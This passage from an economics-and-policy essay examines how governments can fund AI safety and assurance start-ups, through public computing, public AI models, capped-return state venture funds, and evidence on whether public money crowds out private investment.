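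Howell and her co-authors found that the source of research money can change what researchers do with their results. They followed staff at 22 American universities who worked in fields that lost federal funding. These researchers became about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up and twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, and they published less. Part of the reason was a shift to private funders, who often use contracts to claim the results. The AI safety schemes may not do this, so the comparison is loose. But an assurance start-up needs to own its test or be free to use it, so a founder should check the grant agreement for these rights before taking a lab's money.

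### Public computing and public AI

A government can also lend start-ups the computers they need. This doesn't bring them customers, but it lets them raise less money, so earlier investors keep a larger share. Suppose a company worth $15 million before new investment needs $5 million, of which $2 million is for computing. If it raises the full amount, the new investors get 25%, and an earlier investor's 10% stake shrinks to 7.5%. If the government supplies the computing free, the company raises only $3 million, and the earlier investor keeps 8.3%. If the company later sells for $200 million, with no further funding rounds, that investor gets $16.7 million instead of $15 million, an 11% gain.

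Supporters of public AI want governments to do much more than lend computers. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It might be a public alternative to commercial chatbots, a national AI agency organised like a health service, or something like a library that offers access to many models. They argue that officials who build AI will also learn how to regulate it.

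The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for public AI, adds that these systems should permanently remain public goods. It wants public data and computing to lower the cost of entry for entrepreneurs, and a public service to give customers an affordable alternative if the big companies raise prices. The Mozilla Foundation argues in *Public AI* that a market left to itself will favour a narrow set of profitable uses and neglect others, such as detecting illegal mines.

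Governments already fund some open models and shared computing. In 2025, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with published training data. Anyone can build a product on it. Britain opened Isambard-AI the same year, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips that is mainly for researchers. An American pilot programme has shared computing with academics since 2024 and admits start-ups that hold federal grants. The European Union's AI Factories programme goes further by offering start-ups and small companies free time on public supercomputers.

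In June 2026 Britain announced up to £60 million for laboratories at Oxford and University College London. Young (2026), in *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*, reports that the laboratories will develop open-source AI that more businesses and public services can afford to run. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, notes that Britain accepts it can't match the big technology companies on cash and computing. Anthropic's spending commitments for the year after September 2026 average $194 million a day, so the full £60 million would cover less than one day.

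Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI has to be competitive with private systems or it may become irrelevant. A public copy of a frontier model would probably be uncompetitive within months. Cheap models for particular jobs, and data that no company will pay to collect, have a better chance of staying relevant. Public recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda, for example, would still be useful after a dozen new models had been released and replaced.

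Mission-backed companies can use most of these resources, but so can their competitors. Pindo, for example, is an East African voice company in Mozilla's portfolio. If a public dataset saves it $500,000, a rival saves the same amount, and competition will push both to pass much of the saving on to customers. This helps Rwandan bank customers but does little for Mozilla's return. A free public tool can also replace a product that a start-up hoped to sell. The AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. An auditor can save months of work by using it, but a company that sells testing software has to offer something better.

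The Public AI Network argues that private investment locks developers into harmful long-term incentives, so it doesn't see venture funds as allies. It also wants rules to prevent anyone from taking public AI into private ownership. A company that audits a public model fits easily with this position, but a fund that hopes to sell a valuable model in year ten does not.

Another British scheme, DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, also favours shared resources by funding AI assets that many people can use. The department expects total spending of up to £160 million over four years, subject to approval. It aims to screen initial applications within three working days, which should help start-ups that are short of money. It scores full applications on the plan's feasibility, impact, management, and cost and value. Safety isn't a separate criterion, though an applicant could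 argue for it under impact.

A government that offers free computing could easily require every company that uses a public supercomputer to let an independent evaluator test the resulting model. Commercial cloud providers have little reason to impose this condition. The requirement would also create customers for auditors, but it wouldn't reach the frontier labs, because they don't need public machines.

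### When the state takes a smaller share

A government can also invest in a venture fund and agree to keep only a small part of the profit. Suppose a fund raises $100 million, half from the state and half from private investors, and doubles the money in eight years. These figures ignore fees. On equal terms, each side gets $100 million, a return of 9.1% a year. If the state takes only 3% a year, it gets

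$50 million × 1.03^8 = $63.3 million

and the private investors get the other $136.7 million, or 13.4% a year. The extra 4.3 points would nearly make up for the 4.7-point shortfall of older impact funds.

The table shows what happens if the fund does better or worse. It assumes that the two sides share any loss equally.

| Fund pays out after eight years | Private investors, equal terms | Private investors, state capped | State, capped |
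|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $30 million (−6.2% a year) | $30 million (−6.2%) | $30 million |
| $200 million | $100 million (9.1%) | $136.7 million (13.4%) | $63.3 million |
| $300 million | $150 million (14.7%) | $236.7 million (21.4%) | $63.3 million |

In the 1990s, Israel's Yozma programme let private investors buy the government's share of a venture fund at its original cost plus interest, so they kept the rest of the gains if the fund did well.

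A cap on the state's return increases private investors' gains when investments do well, whereas a first-loss agreement reduces their losses when investments do badly. Research on tax credits suggests that venture investors care more about the gains. Most American states offer tax credits to angels, wealthy people who invest their own money in young companies. Howell and four colleagues found that the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18%, but didn't appear to create high-tech companies or jobs. Much of the money went to slow-growing firms or to deals that would have happened anyway. Experienced investors largely ignored the credits, and one explained, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss."

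The cap should worry a cautious fund because it can reward private investors for gambles that lower the fund's average return. Suppose the manager can choose between a plan that is sure to turn the $100 million into $200 million and a gamble that pays $340 million or $40 million with equal chances. The gamble averages $190 million, so private investors on equal terms would reject it. With the cap, they would get $276.7 million or $20 million from the gamble, an average of $148.3 million, compared with $136.7 million from the safe plan. The state's average would fall from $63.3 million to $41.7 million. A government could reduce this problem by offering the cap only to funds that keep to a stated purpose, such as backing auditors that no lab owns.

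In the main example, the state gives up $36.7 million to attract $50 million of private capital. That $36.7 million could instead pay for about 244 research grants of $150,000, which at Howell's rate would lead to 22 more venture-backed companies. The comparison is rough, because the state gives up the money only if the fund succeeds, and does so eight years later. Still, the capped fund would have to do a lot of good to beat the grants.

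### Does public investment drive out private money?

Governments have invested in start-ups for decades. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies with government-backed investors, private investors or both. Companies with both raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed ones. Companies with both were also more likely to reach a successful sale or stock market listing, mostly because they had raised more. Markets with more government-backed venture money had more venture-funded companies, which suggests that public money largely added to private money.

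Government-backed funds may join the most promising deals, which would make mixed funding look better than it is. An earlier version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), tested for this statistically and concluded that it didn't explain the results. It also found that companies did worse when a large part of their money came from government-backed funds, mainly if they had raised it when private venture capital was plentiful. Mixed funding improved results only when the government supported a venture firm without owning it outright.

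If a fund that is half public supplies a fifth of an AI company's funding, the state's share is only a tenth, and the company's money is still mostly private. But private money for AI is more plentiful than ever, and heavy public investment did worst when private money was plentiful. A state that buys into a fashionable AI start-up today will probably pay a high price for shares that other investors wanted. The same money would do more for a company that evaluates AI systems and that ordinary investors have turned down.

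The evidence from Canada is less encouraging. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found signs that government-backed funds there crowded out private investors and gave companies less useful help. They call the evidence suggestive and say it can't settle whether the programmes did more harm than good.

Howell lists the economist Josh Lerner among the critics who argue that governments may fund the wrong projects or ones that would have gone ahead anyway. But in a 2000 study of the American small-business grants, Lerner found that early winners grew faster than similar companies without grants. The same year, another economist, Scott Wallsten, found that the grants had crowded out private spending. Both used data from the 1980s, and neither could compare near-winners with near-losers as Howell later did.

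Officials may also favour well-connected companies or those in a minister's district. The energy grants had some protection against this, because the people who ranked applicants didn't decide how many would win. A state venture fund makes fewer and larger investments, so each one attracts more lobbying. The fund can let a private manager choose the companies, as Yozma did, but it then has to write its public purpose into the contract, because the manager's share of the profit doesn't reward her for pursuing it.

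### State money without a safety mission

State investment in AI can have little to do with safety, as it does at Intrepid Growth Partners, an investment firm with offices in Toronto and London. Stanciuc (2026), in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*, reports that more than 80 limited partners joined the firm's first fund. Five of those named are state or state-backed investors from Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Britain and Canada. The firm's nine companies include PhysicsX, which makes AI tools for engineers, and StackAdapt, which sells advertising software.

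Neither company has AI assurance as its main business. The Canadian and British AI ministers both welcomed the fund, but they talked about companies that can grow worldwide and the appeal of British founders. An economic development bank can reasonably support this, but Intrepid isn't a public-interest fund, because its state investors want growth at home and a return. The fund is 15 times the size of Mozilla Ventures' first fund. If the five state investors supplied even a fifth of the money, their share would be $105 million, about ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

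In principle, a government is the ideal limited partner for a safety fund. An ordinary investor gains nothing when a testing tool prevents fraud against strangers, but a government benefits when its citizens are protected. But governments also compete with one another, and each wants its own companies to lead. On 2 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme that backs British companies to develop cutting-edge technology. As the title suggests, the scheme aims to strengthen defence and make government cheaper.

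This kind of competition can serve plural AI, because more countries end up with developers of their own. It also works against slower development, because countries, like labs, won't wait for each other. A minister who makes a national company delay a model while foreign rivals carry on will have to explain the lost jobs. States could agree to make outside testing a condition of all their AI investments, without any of them having to act alone. The four countries behind Intrepid's fund could be a small first group.

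For now, funding for AI safety is tiny compared with investment in AI companies. National Technology News' *UK government launches AI assurance roadmap* reported the £11 million assurance fund alongside £2.9 billion of investment in British AI firms, more than 260 times as much. The AI Safety Fund totals roughly $10 million, an amount American AI companies raised about every seven minutes in the first half of 2026.

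Public money can be useful without matching those amounts, because a safety tool costs far less than a frontier model. The hypothetical testing tool that loses $3 million a year but saves the public $20 million would be a good use of public money. But the AI Safety Fund's entire $10 million would cover that one tool's losses for only a little over three years.
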